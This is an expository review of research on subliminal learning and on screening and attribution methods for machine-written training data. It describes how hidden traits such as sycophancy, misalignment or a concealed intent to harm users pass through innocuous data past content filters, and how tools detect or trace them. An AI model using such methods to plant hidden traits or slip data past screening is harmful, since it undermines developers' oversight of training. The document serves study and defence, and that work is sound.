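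log Pr(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

One vector, φ, depends on the instruction, and the other, ψ, depends on the question and the response. With about 10,000 dimensions, the approximation captures much of the structure. An instruction about owls shifts φ in some direction v. It makes a response more likely when that response's ψ has a positive inner product with v, which is true of some lists of numbers. Each list's ψ may align only slightly with v, but fine-tuning on thousands of these lists adds up their effects, and the student behaves as if it had been given the instruction.

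This account treats ψ as roughly the same in different models, so it predicts that some data should carry a trait between them, and that a teacher doesn't need to write the data. Instead, one can start with ordinary preference data, which pairs a better and a worse response to each question, and select the pairs that a hidden instruction would favour. To test this, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used a small OLMo model to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. Training on the selected pairs increased sycophancy or misalignment, depending on the instruction, even in unrelated models.

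Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector in the teacher model, and that the student learns a similar vector. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, its internal values as it processes text, to change its behaviour. When the team removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, the resulting data passed on almost none of the trait. Undoing the matching change in the student removed more than half of the trait.

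This account also helps predict which traits transfer. Of the 16 animals the team tried in a Qwen model, four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had vectors that couldn't produce the preference directly, and none of the four transferred. Different models represent the same idea with different vectors, which would explain why transfer between them is weak. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives a related account, in which small biases in the teacher's sampling accumulate in the student as movement along a trait direction.

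Hadley and Gultepe argue that the link between owls and particular numbers is mostly noise. In their account, teacher and student share the same accidental connections, so the numbers can pass the trait to the student but not to a different model. They tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy version as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if the signal came from meaningful associations. The result is suggestive, but it comes from one kind of noise test on two models, and they acknowledge that noise may not be the main cause in an unaltered model.

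Hadley and Gultepe's results conflict in part with the steering-vector account. They found a vector in students whose teachers had one added, but not in students whose teachers had an instruction. Different definitions may explain part of the conflict, since Hadley and Gultepe built their cat vector from requests to talk about cats, while Blank, Bhatia and colleagues built theirs from the instruction itself. But definitions can't explain all of it, because Hadley and Gultepe also trained a vector directly on the instructed teacher's data, and it didn't reliably pass on the trait. The two teams ran their main tests of this question on different models, and neither result settles it.

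*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up the teacher's trait along with similar ones. The noise account does not easily explain this, because if the link between trait and data were close to random, there would be no obvious reason for similar traits to transfer too.

Tang and colleagues found that the signal can also be very simple. They counted how often an animal-loving teacher used each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers independently at those rates. The artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect. So the signal may take different forms in different models. A program could detect that a teacher used some numbers too often, but a reader would see no connection between those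 numbers and, say, elephants.

The method of training is in dispute too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights alone. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues likewise saw no transfer in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did see it with full training, but in a model with 160 million parameters. LoRA is therefore not essential, though the evidence for large models trained in full is thin. (OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Cloud and colleagues' results on GPT-4.1 don't help here.)

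### Finding a trait nobody has named

Hadley and Gultepe compared the original model's activations as it read 512 subliminal lists and 512 ordinary ones, and found no trace of the animal. They then looked at gradients, which show the direction in which training on the data would push the model. When the teacher had a steering vector, the gradients pointed partly towards the right animal in Gemma, and less clearly in Llama. When the teacher had an instruction instead, neither activations nor gradients showed anything useful. Even the partial success depended on comparing the gradients with the correct vector, which an auditor who doesn't know the trait won't have.

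Hu and colleagues had much more success by searching for the teacher's instruction. On average, a teacher's actual instruction makes its data at least as probable as any other instruction would. Their method, SALVE, first finds a set of artificial input vectors that makes the data as probable as possible, then has the model put those vectors into words. It builds the wording one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that fit the data best. SALVE recovered a description of an assistant with "a profound love for cats" from number lists that a cat-loving teacher wrote.

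Across four animals, SALVE named the right one in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method based on the same idea was right in 17, and seven other ways of searching for an instruction were never right. On the preference pairs, at least one of three SALVE runs gave a description that revealed the sycophancy or misalignment for almost every model, while randomly chosen pairs almost always gave something generic. The descriptions can include invented details, such as a warning about being judgmental about carbs in one of those for sycophancy.

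SALVE recovered the animal even from data that had barely changed the student. Two Llama models showed little sign of the trait after normal training, but the trait appeared when Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens to the student's standing instructions during both training and testing. A developer therefore can't rule out hidden traits in a dataset by training one student on it and finding nothing wrong.

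Researchers had planted a trait in every dataset in these tests, and most of the datasets had a real instruction to recover. A single description also tends to capture only the strongest effect in a dataset. A weak trait among millions of useful examples would be much harder to find.

STIFLE, a method from Egan and colleagues, requires neither a description of the trait nor a list of candidates. One teacher writes several datasets on different subjects, and the developer trains a separate copy of the base model on each. The method then searches for a change that is nearly the same size in every copy. Suppose three copies change by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in one direction, and by 4, 0.5 and 9 in another. The second change is larger on average, but it varies with the subject, so it is probably a skill. STIFLE in effect divides the average change in each direction by the variance, which gives 150 for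 the first direction and about 0.4 for the second.

Egan and colleagues tested this on nine animals and ten kinds of data, finding the direction from nine datasets and applying it to the tenth. They report that subtracting the right amount of the direction removed the preference in every case with almost no effect on performance, though they had no performance measure for code. Pushing the model much further along the same line made it mention the animal when answering questions such as the capital of France, so a person could identify the trait.

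STIFLE provably finds the trait if the teacher passes it on consistently, the tasks don't require it, and the datasets are varied enough. Otherwise it still returns a direction, which may be a harmless stylistic habit. It would miss a trait that appears only in some circumstances, such as a backdoor, if the trait were spread unevenly across the datasets. All the tests used one Qwen model with LoRA.

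A developer may not even need the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies traits directly from the change in a student's weights.

### Models that learn from their own output

Self-generated data comes close to the conditions in which subliminal learning is strongest, because the generator is the student itself or a near relative. But a model that trains on a fair sample of its own output should not be expected to gain a trait it lacks. In the theorem, d is zero, so Jd is zero too. The average gradient is also zero for sampled text, because the model already writes each response as often as it appears in the data. Chance can still change the model a little, but not towards any particular trait.

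Self-generated data is rarely a fair sample, however. Developers often generate examples with a detailed instruction and then omit that instruction from the training data, as Cloud and colleagues did with owls. If the instruction asks for a ruthless examiner, a student model trained on the resulting exam questions may pick up some of the ruthlessness. Filters and rewards also favour some outputs over others, so training changes the model. In a self-play curriculum, the changed model then writes the next round of data.

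A trait could also pass between versions of the same model. For example, a developer might find that a model has become dishonest and retrain from an earlier version, but keep some of the maths solutions that the dishonest model wrote. Because the two models share a starting point, the solutions could pass on the dishonesty even if nothing in them looks wrong. Tang and colleagues tested something similar with versions saved at different points in Pythia's pretraining. They gave a version from step 85,000 an animal preference, then trained other versions on numbers it generated. Later versions picked up a stronger preference than an unaltered copy of the step-85,000 version did.

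Even text that a student model wrote itself can carry another model's trait. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a passage and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues gave the teacher a preference for bears and screened the student's passages for any mention of them. The preference still transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A few hundred passages, used repeatedly, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

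In this case the signal was partly visible in the teacher's token probabilities, though not in the text. Bear-related words appeared among the teacher's ten most likely tokens over a hundred times as often as among the original model's. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the comparison, transfer fell sharply, though not always to zero. A developer who keeps the teacher's probabilities along with the passages could therefore find much of the signal, but the passages alone would leave no record of it.

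### What happens in realistic training

No one has publicly shown that a released model picked up a serious fault this way by accident, or tested for the effect in a self-play curriculum. Most of the evidence concerns favourite animals in small or medium-sized models, with teacher models that researchers had deliberately biased. Ye and colleagues found that methods based on subliminal learning worked better for preferences than for open-ended behaviours, which is mildly reassuring. The effect can also be fragile. In Egan and colleagues' work, student models trained on worked reasoning showed only a weak preference until the test questions also asked for reasoning in the same format.

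The closest thing to a realistic case comes from Olmo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model factual questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after the next stage, which trains on preference pairs.

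In many of these pairs, the better response came from a large Qwen model and the worse one from a very small one. The large model gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the small one. A student model trained only on these pairs gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the better and worse labels cut that to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the ratio of the two teachers' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate.

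This differs somewhat from the owl experiment, because the teachers and the student came from different families, the data was ordinary conversation, and the student learned from the contrast between two models. Training on the better responses alone had less than half the effect. But nobody had planted the trait, and a reader would have had little chance of finding it. Only 11 conversations in the dataset of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't abandon a correct answer to please the user in any of them.

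Blank, Ying and colleagues then tried to find and remove the examples responsible, using a method that had worked for other unwanted behaviours. Filtering out as many as 60,000 examples had little effect on the sycophancy, so the signal seems to be spread thinly across the whole dataset. The developers could still have reduced the sycophancy by choosing different teachers, since responses from a varied pool of models had a much smaller effect.

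## What can automated screening find in the data before training?

No one reading the data would have spotted the source of Olmo 3's sycophancy. Software can examine every preference pair and measure things a reader can't see, such as a model's internal activity as it processes the text. Several tools of this kind appeared in 2025 and 2026. Most can rank datasets by risk better than chance, but none can yet show that a dataset is safe.

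### What content filters miss

The simplest tool is a content filter, a model that labels each example as harmful or harmless. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tried two filters on data that was false but contained nothing harmful. They had a Qwen model answer questions based on a false claim, such as that Britain voted to remain in the European Union in 2016, and then trained the same model on its answers. They made two versions of the data for each of twelve facts. For one, they instructed the model to answer incorrectly and never admit it. For the other, their instructions described a world in which the claim was true. They left both sets of instructions out of the training data.

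The first version made the model more misaligned than the second on 11 of the 12 facts, as judged by its answers to unrelated questions. The filters flagged very little in either version. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, flagged at most 2.25% of any false-fact dataset, and a GPT-4o judge at most 1.25%. Both flagged most examples of openly bad medical and financial advice, but Llama Guard also flagged 49% of a set of prudent financial advice, so it was partly reacting to the subject.

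Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the misalignment comes from training a model to state things it still represents as false. R-Zero's wrong labels are the answers the solver itself favours. If Villegas-Suarez and colleagues are right, these labels may cause less misalignment than we would expect from their number, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Anthropic's October 2026 stress test, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that training data can also pass stronger safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

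### Asking a model to predict the effect

An auditor model reads a sample of the data and predicts the effects of training on it. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 86% in Ye and colleagues' study, which looks promising, but every dataset there had a side effect.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) posed a question closer to the one a developer faces, which is whether training a given model on a given dataset will make a particular failure, such as deception, clearly more common. They built over 5,000 of these questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. To find the answers, they trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions about each failure. They then tested forecasters on the five strongest models, using datasets kept out of the forecasters' training. The answer was yes about 22% of the time.

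On a version of the test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. Chen, Lee and colleagues also report AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher score to a random case where the failure appeared than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Leading models given only a prompt had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, and an open model the team trained on past results reached 0.68.

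The team's own system reached 0.80. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and reports any corrupting patterns. A model then scores how deliberately the data pushes towards each failure. Finally, a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, combines four numbers into a probability:

- the score for the failure in question
- the highest score for any failure
- how often this failure appeared after other training runs
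- how often the model already shows it

The formula relies almost entirely on the highest score for any failure, so it is probably better at recognising a generally corrupting dataset than at predicting which failure will follow. Its average squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always predicting 22%. The improvement is real but not enough to justify approving a dataset.

Chen, Lee and colleagues also used the system's scores to decide which examples to remove from 1,000 ordinary chat conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, training on the filtered data added the least misalignment, or tied for the least, in all four models tested. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the misalignment score rose by 0.09 with filtering and 0.13 without it, a difference within the margin of error. Removing the same number of examples at random sometimes worked about as well.

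### Measuring a trait inside the model

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers could screen data with persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as dishonesty. The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect answers that show the trait and matching answers that don't, and average the model's activations over each set.
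2. Subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length 1. This is the persona vector, v.
3. Have the untrained model read a training example, and average its activations over the answer to get a. The projection a·v measures how far the example lies in the direction of the trait.
4. Average the projections over the dataset, and subtract the average for a matched dataset without the suspected fault.

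Suppose a model's activations contain only two numbers, rather than the usual thousands, and average (4, 5) for dishonest answers and (1, 1) for honest ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). A training answer with activations (3, 2) has a projection of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. If the correct answer to the same question has activations (1, 2), its projection is 2.2, so the training answer lies 1.2 further towards dishonesty.

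An answer with activations (7, −1) also has a projection of 3.4, although the model represents it very differently. The projection keeps only the component along v, so a developer finds only the traits they thought to measure.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested the method on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. Within each subject, the dishonesty projection generally rose as the answers became more wrong, and so did the misalignment after training. But the starting levels differed between subjects. When the team pooled all the datasets, the correlation between the dishonesty projection and misalignment was only 0.05, so no single cut-off would have worked. (Projections for Machiavellianism held up better, at 0.78.)

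On the false facts, both versions projected further towards hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness than true answers did, so the vectors detected something that the content filters missed. But the two versions scored about the same even though one did more damage, so the vectors were apparently detecting that the answers were false, not how much damage they did. In a direct comparison of the two versions on seven facts, only the sycophancy vector separated them on every fact. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this vector was detecting the instruction to go along with the false claim.

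### Describing a whole dataset

Developers can also start from the data and look for what distinguishes the answers that training rewards. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) did this for Dolci, Olmo 3's post-training data. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts, such as refusing a request or including a link.

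The software groups related features, groups preference pairs on similar subjects, and looks for features that appear more often in the better answers than in the worse ones. Suppose that in 40% of the pairs on sensitive topics, only the better answer contains links, and in 10%, only the worse answer does. The difference is 30 points. If the difference in the rest of the data is 5 points, the score is 30 minus 5, or 25, and the developer can expect training to add links particularly to answers on sensitive topics.

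Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs and measured how its features changed. Their predictions explained 90% of the variation in these changes across the whole dataset, and 58% for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. Both figures come from comparing predicted feature changes with measured ones, on prompts from the same dataset, so they don't show that the software described the behaviour correctly.

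The behavioural tests are more convincing. The method had suggested that some pairs taught the model to comply with unsafe requests, and after training the model did refuse fewer of those requests. It also became more sycophantic about speculative physics and included more links in its answers on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented. Many of the prompt groups behind such specific habits make up about 0.1% of the data, so someone reading a small random sample would probably miss them.

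This is the most useful of these tools for finding a problem that nobody has named. It still depends on the features that the autoencoder has learned, and on another model to describe them. It also needs examples to compare. Bhalla and colleagues tested it only on preference pairs, which a self-play curriculum doesn't have, but their reasoning would apply equally to attempts that earned high and low rewards.

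### Recovering a hidden instruction

A base model, which has had no post-training, may help a developer recover the lost prompt behind a batch of data. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) had a small Olmo 3 model answer everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. Hidden instructions told the model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully because it had no opportunity to do harm. Filters then removed any answer that looked suspicious.

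The base model reads each answer x to a question q under two descriptions of the assistant, one with the secret desire (A) and one neutral (B). The score is

log P(x | A, q) − log P(x | B, q).

A score of 0.7 means the answer is about twice as likely under the first description. One such answer is weak evidence, but scores can be added across answers. With 30 answers, the method separated the secretly harmful model from an ordinary one with an AUROC of 0.94. When Amram asked GPT-4.1 directly which model had written the answers, its AUROC was 0.48, and the model that wrote them scored 0.36. The method can also detect some subliminal signals in number lists.

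The developer has to guess the instruction before testing for it. When Amram offered six possible instructions, the base model picked the right one 56% of the time from 30 answers, compared with 17% by chance. Testing for a vaguer description, an assistant with some hidden intention, also flagged a model that was only instructed to love owls.

Finding the instruction reveals part of the data's origin, and perhaps its purpose, but not how the data will affect a model trained on it. Amram trained new models on the secretly harmful answers, and these models were no more harmful than the controls on the questions tested.

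### Why self-generated data is harder to screen

All these tests used datasets that were complete before training began. In a self-play curriculum, data is generated during training, so developers have to screen it as it appears. How hard this is depends on the method. R-Zero generates a batch of questions before each round of solver training, so developers can pause and check them. The Absolute Zero Reasoner generates up to 192 tasks at every step and trains on them immediately.

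The model also changes during training, so a forecast made for the original model may not apply to the current one. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors taken from early in pretraining could still steer a model after post-training, so developers might not need to recalculate them at every step. But the paper tested ordinary post-training, not hundreds of steps on tasks the model wrote for itself. Chen, Lee and colleagues tested their forecaster only on supervised fine-tuning with 1,000 examples, and say that reinforcement learning still needs testing.

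The cheapest screener for self-generated data is the model that wrote it, but that model probably has the same blind spots when it screens as when it writes. In Amram's test, it did worse than chance at recognising its own secretly harmful answers. If it keeps training on data it has approved, what it approves may also change. Using another company's model isn't enough by itself, since GPT-4.1 did no better than chance. Changing the method did help. A Qwen base model, from a different family, scored 0.82 on the Olmo answers by comparing likelihoods.

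An effect can also come from a mixture of data and not from any part of it alone. *Homeopathic Learning* trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and got an obsolete name. The model then answered Michael like someone from the nineteenth century only 8% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users got modern names raised the figure to 72%, and the model rarely answered anyone else this way. This is probably because the first set doesn't show whether the old names are linked to Michael or to birds in general, and the added examples show that they are linked to Michael.

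A developer who audited the two sets separately would probably have passed both. Self-play makes this harder because the mixture changes as the model learns, and developers usually combine the results with other data. Bhalla and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They removed examples of questionable fan fiction from Dolci's preference pairs, but the trained model still wrote more of it than before. They then found many more similar examples in the data from the previous training stage.

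### Training a small model to find out

The alternative to screening is to train a model on the data and then test the model. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on one of their datasets took between 28 and 42 minutes on a single GPU, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model took about an hour and a half to two hours.

They compared this with a shortcut that needs no training. It averages the model's activations over the training data, adds that average to the activations while the untrained model answers test questions, and looks at how the answers change. This took about 8 minutes for Qwen and 12 for Gemma. The team tried it on datasets that looked innocent but carried a hidden preference, with these results for Qwen:

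| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are good. The third has the right direction but misses almost all of the effect, and the fourth has the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data also made the model stop choosing New York, and the team couldn't explain why. The predictions are also the best results from a range of settings, and a developer might not know which setting to choose without training the model anyway. For a single dataset, saving half an hour isn't worth this much uncertainty.

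A trial run can catch effects that nobody understands, as long as the tests cover them. It would have shown which version of each false fact did more damage, which the filters and persona vectors could not show. But ordinary tests would miss the nineteenth-century persona unless a test question happened to come from Michael.

A trial on a small sample can also miss an effect that the full dataset would produce. In another *Homeopathic Learning* experiment, a teacher model told to answer only in German wrote lists of numbers for a small Gemma model to learn from. On their own, 30,000 lists had little or no effect. With 100,000, in one run, the model answered Michael in German 74% of the time.

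Results from a trial on a smaller or different model may not hold for the real one. Many of the most surprising side effects that Ye and colleagues found in a small Qwen model did not appear in all the other models they tested. In a study by Chen, Lee and colleagues, forecasters who were shown how weaker models behaved after training on the same data still made worse predictions than the researchers' own system, which was not given those results. Trials are most informative when run on a copy of the real model with the full data mixture, but these are also the most expensive.

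For self-play, a half-hour trial at each of the Absolute Zero Reasoner's 500 steps would occupy a GPU for more than ten days. Running the whole curriculum once with a small model takes less compute, but the small model will write its own tasks, so this tests the method and not the data that the larger model will train on. Developers can instead save the model at intervals, test each saved version widely, and return to an earlier one if they find a fault. By then the model has already learned from the data, and they still have to work out which part of it caused the fault.

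## How far can a model's behaviour be traced back to machine-written examples?

A developer who finds that a saved version of a model has started giving dishonest answers may want to know which training examples are responsible. Training-data attribution measures an example's influence by how the answer would have changed if that example had been absent. The direct test is to retrain the model without it. Testing a million examples one at a time would take a million training runs, so researchers estimate the result instead.

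### The influence function

The standard way to estimate a training example's effect on a model is the influence function, a statistical method from the 1970s. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. It starts from the loss, which measures how badly the model does on an example. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, so training on an example tends to move the parameters in some direction.

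1. Training settles at parameters θ*, where the average loss over all n examples is lowest. Each example still pulls, but the pulls cancel out.
2. Remove an example z, whose gradient is g. The remaining pulls no longer cancel, so the parameters move until they do.
3. The size of the move depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the pulls change as the parameters move. A matrix called the Hessian, H, holds these curvatures. The move is roughly H⁻¹g/n.
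4. An output f then changes by that move multiplied by f's own gradient:

change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ g

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and learns to match ten numbers, with loss ½(θ − y)² for each number y. The numbers average 5, so training ends at θ = 5. One of them is 14, and the output of interest is 3θ, which is 15. The gradient for the 14 is 5 − 14 = −9, and the curvature is 1. Removing the 14 should therefore change θ by −9/10 = −0.9 and the output by −2.7, to 12.3. Retraining on the other nine numbers, which average 4, gives exactly 12. The estimate understates the change by 10% because the removed example was a tenth of the data. With a thousand examples, the error would be about 0.1% of the change.

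Neural networks break the assumptions in this derivation. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss may curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The Hessian is also far too big to invert directly, since it has 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters.

### Approximations for large models

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that avoid computing the full Hessian. GradSim leaves the Hessian out and measures how similar two gradients are. TrackStar estimates it from how compressed gradients vary together across many examples. K-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from about 280 trillion to about 34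 million.

A refined version of K-FAC made the first large studies possible. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that the influential examples were related to the output in more abstract ways in larger models. They also found that an example's influence dropped almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order.

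Later tests were discouraging. Li, Zhao and colleagues found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that influence functions did poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. More fundamentally, they argued that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on three practical tasks and found that no single method was best at all of them.

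*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), the most accurate current method, drops the assumption that training reached a minimum. It gives every training example a weight of 1, then works backwards through every training step to calculate how a small change in each example's weight would affect the final output. It also fixes the random choices, such as data order, so the result applies to one particular model rather than to an average over models the same data might have produced.

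Researchers tested the predictions by removing a random 1% of the data, retraining the model, and comparing the actual change in its loss on test questions with the predicted change. For a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97. Two leading earlier methods did no better than random guessing. The predictions became less accurate as the researchers removed more data, as expected from a calculation based on small changes.

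The drawback is that each output needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computing as the original training run. A developer could do this for one worrying answer from a fine-tuned model, but not for thousands. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computing needed by running backward passes on well-chosen combinations of outputs and estimating the individual results from those. Their largest language model has only 92 million parameters, so nobody knows yet how well the method works on full-size models.

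### Does influence find the right examples?

MAGIC can predict the effect of removing random batches, with a correlation of 0.97, but its highest-scoring examples may still not make sense to a developer as an explanation.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested this for the methods that need less computation. They trained small GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. They kept only the test cases that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong. They then checked how many of the ten sentences a method ranked as most influential came from the removed set. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% did. For "himself" and "herself", at most 30% did, while a keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the figure was at most 35%.

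Some of the misses are reasonable. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the most influential sentences for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. A model trained on thousands of mentions of Paris may tend to answer "Paris" for that reason alone. Other misses look like mistakes, such as fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." that scored highly, probably because of how the team scaled the scores.

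Repetition causes a different problem. If a thousand examples teach the same habit, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets an attribution score near zero even though together they are the whole cause. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that such redundancy makes attribution less accurate. Machine-written data is especially prone to redundancy because one generator's habits recur throughout. Olmo 3's sycophancy, which persisted after the removal of 60,000 examples, may be an extreme case.

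The result also depends on which output is being explained. Most studies use the model's loss on one answer, but a developer worried about dishonesty wants to explain a tendency. *Concept Influence* (2026) works with any measure of behaviour that has a gradient, including one based on the model's internal activity. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that measuring a concept finds the relevant examples more directly, while the usual loss tends to find examples that share only general features with the question.

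### Finding matching text

Some tools for tracing outputs look for matching text rather than estimating causes. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches an Olmo model's training data for long word-for-word matches with a response. This works well for finding a copied sentence or checking whether a claim appeared in the data. But the model may have learned the claim from other documents that worded it differently. An influential example may also share no words with the output, as when training on lists of numbers made models prefer owls.

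In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) look for the document that supports a model's answer, even when the wording differs. Their benchmark, FakeWiki, has 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, all written by language models. The researchers trained nine models on the articles, along with paraphrases and decoys. A decoy keeps an article's subject and style but removes or changes the facts needed for the answer. The models then answered questions, some of them disguised by role-play or irrelevant text, and software had to identify the source of each answer.

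The best existing search method put a correct source in its top ten for 37.3% of the answers. The team's own system, trained partly on the decoys, reached 52.2%. Even with that system, a developer who read all ten documents would miss the source nearly half the time, and a real training set contains far more than the benchmark's few thousand articles. The benchmark also tests only whether a search finds the training document. If a model wrote that document from a web page, as with much of Trinity Large's data, the search can't trace the fact back to that page.

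### From the example to the generator

If attribution leads to a machine-written example, the developer may want to know why the generator wrote it that way. Part of the answer is in the prompt, but the rest may be in the generator's own training data, and finding it would mean running attribution again, this time on the generator.

For a document u in the generator's training data, the two steps combine like this:

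effect of u on f ≈ Σ r(x) · ∂ log p(x)/∂w

The sum is over the generated examples x. The first factor, r(x), is the influence of x on the final model's behaviour f. The second measures how the log-probability of the generator writing x changes with w, the weight of u in the generator's training. The formula uses probability because generators sample their text. A tiny change to the generator's parameters will usually leave a given sentence exactly as it was, or else replace it with a different one, but the sentence's probability changes gradually with the parameters.

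Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A generator writes 1,000 examples, and 200 of them use the word "elucidate". Each of those 200 makes the final model 0.01 percentage points more likely to answer a formal question with code, and the other 800 have no effect. Without a certain old textbook in its training data, the generator would have used the word in 18% of its examples and not 20%. For each example with the word, the change relative to its probability is 0.02/0.20 = 0.1. The textbook's effect is therefore 200 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.2 percentage points. (Counting directly gives the same answer, since 20 fewer examples at 0.01 points each is also 0.2.)

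Errors multiply along this chain. If each step could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true effect could be from 0.05 to 0.8 points. Retraining the generator without the textbook and sampling a new batch wouldn't give a reliable estimate either, because two batches of 1,000 from the same generator would typically differ by about 18 uses of "elucidate" by chance, nearly as many as the 20 that the textbook accounts for.

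No published method appears to carry out the whole calculation for a language model, but methods exist for parts of it. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (2020) traces the influence of pretraining data on a fine-tuned model, and *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) does the same for language models. In both, the model's weights pass directly from the first stage to the second, so neither method has to account for sampled text.

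In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) calculate the exact influence of each generated text example on a target model and use it as a reward for training the generator. They prove that, under certain conditions, this comes close to optimising the target model's behaviour directly. In one experiment, the generator learned to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training GPT-2 on the paraphrases wrote a QR code into the model's weights.

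They wanted to control a generator, but the same derivative would help trace one back. Their results also show how accurate the first step may need to be. The method failed when they calculated influence as if the target model trained by plain gradient descent, but worked when they used Adam, the usual optimiser. For a single training step, the plain version amounts to comparing gradients, much as GradSim does.

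Often the second step is impossible because the developer doesn't have the generator's training data. Much of Olmo 3's reasoning data, for instance, came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, whose training data isn't public. Self-generated data is easier to trace because the same developer made both the generator and the final model.

If a developer doesn't know which model wrote an example, it may be possible to identify the model from the text. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, identified the generator of passages about financial risk with 98.7% accuracy. Paraphrasing the passages reduced this to 53.1%, and rewriting their style reduced it to 29.0%. A good lineage record, a log of how each example was made, would make such guesses unnecessary. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, point out that no attribution score can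 replace this record, because examples with identical text can come from different sources, and a method that uses only the examples can't distinguish them.

Developers who keep good records can trace a behaviour back to how the training data was generated. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues did this in *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) for small models that make predictions from tables. A program, not a language model, generated 5,000 training tasks and recorded what went into each one, such as missing values or a misleading shortcut. When the team removed the most influential 5% of tasks and retrained, the average score on real datasets fell by 0.013, compared with 0.002 when they removed a random 5%.

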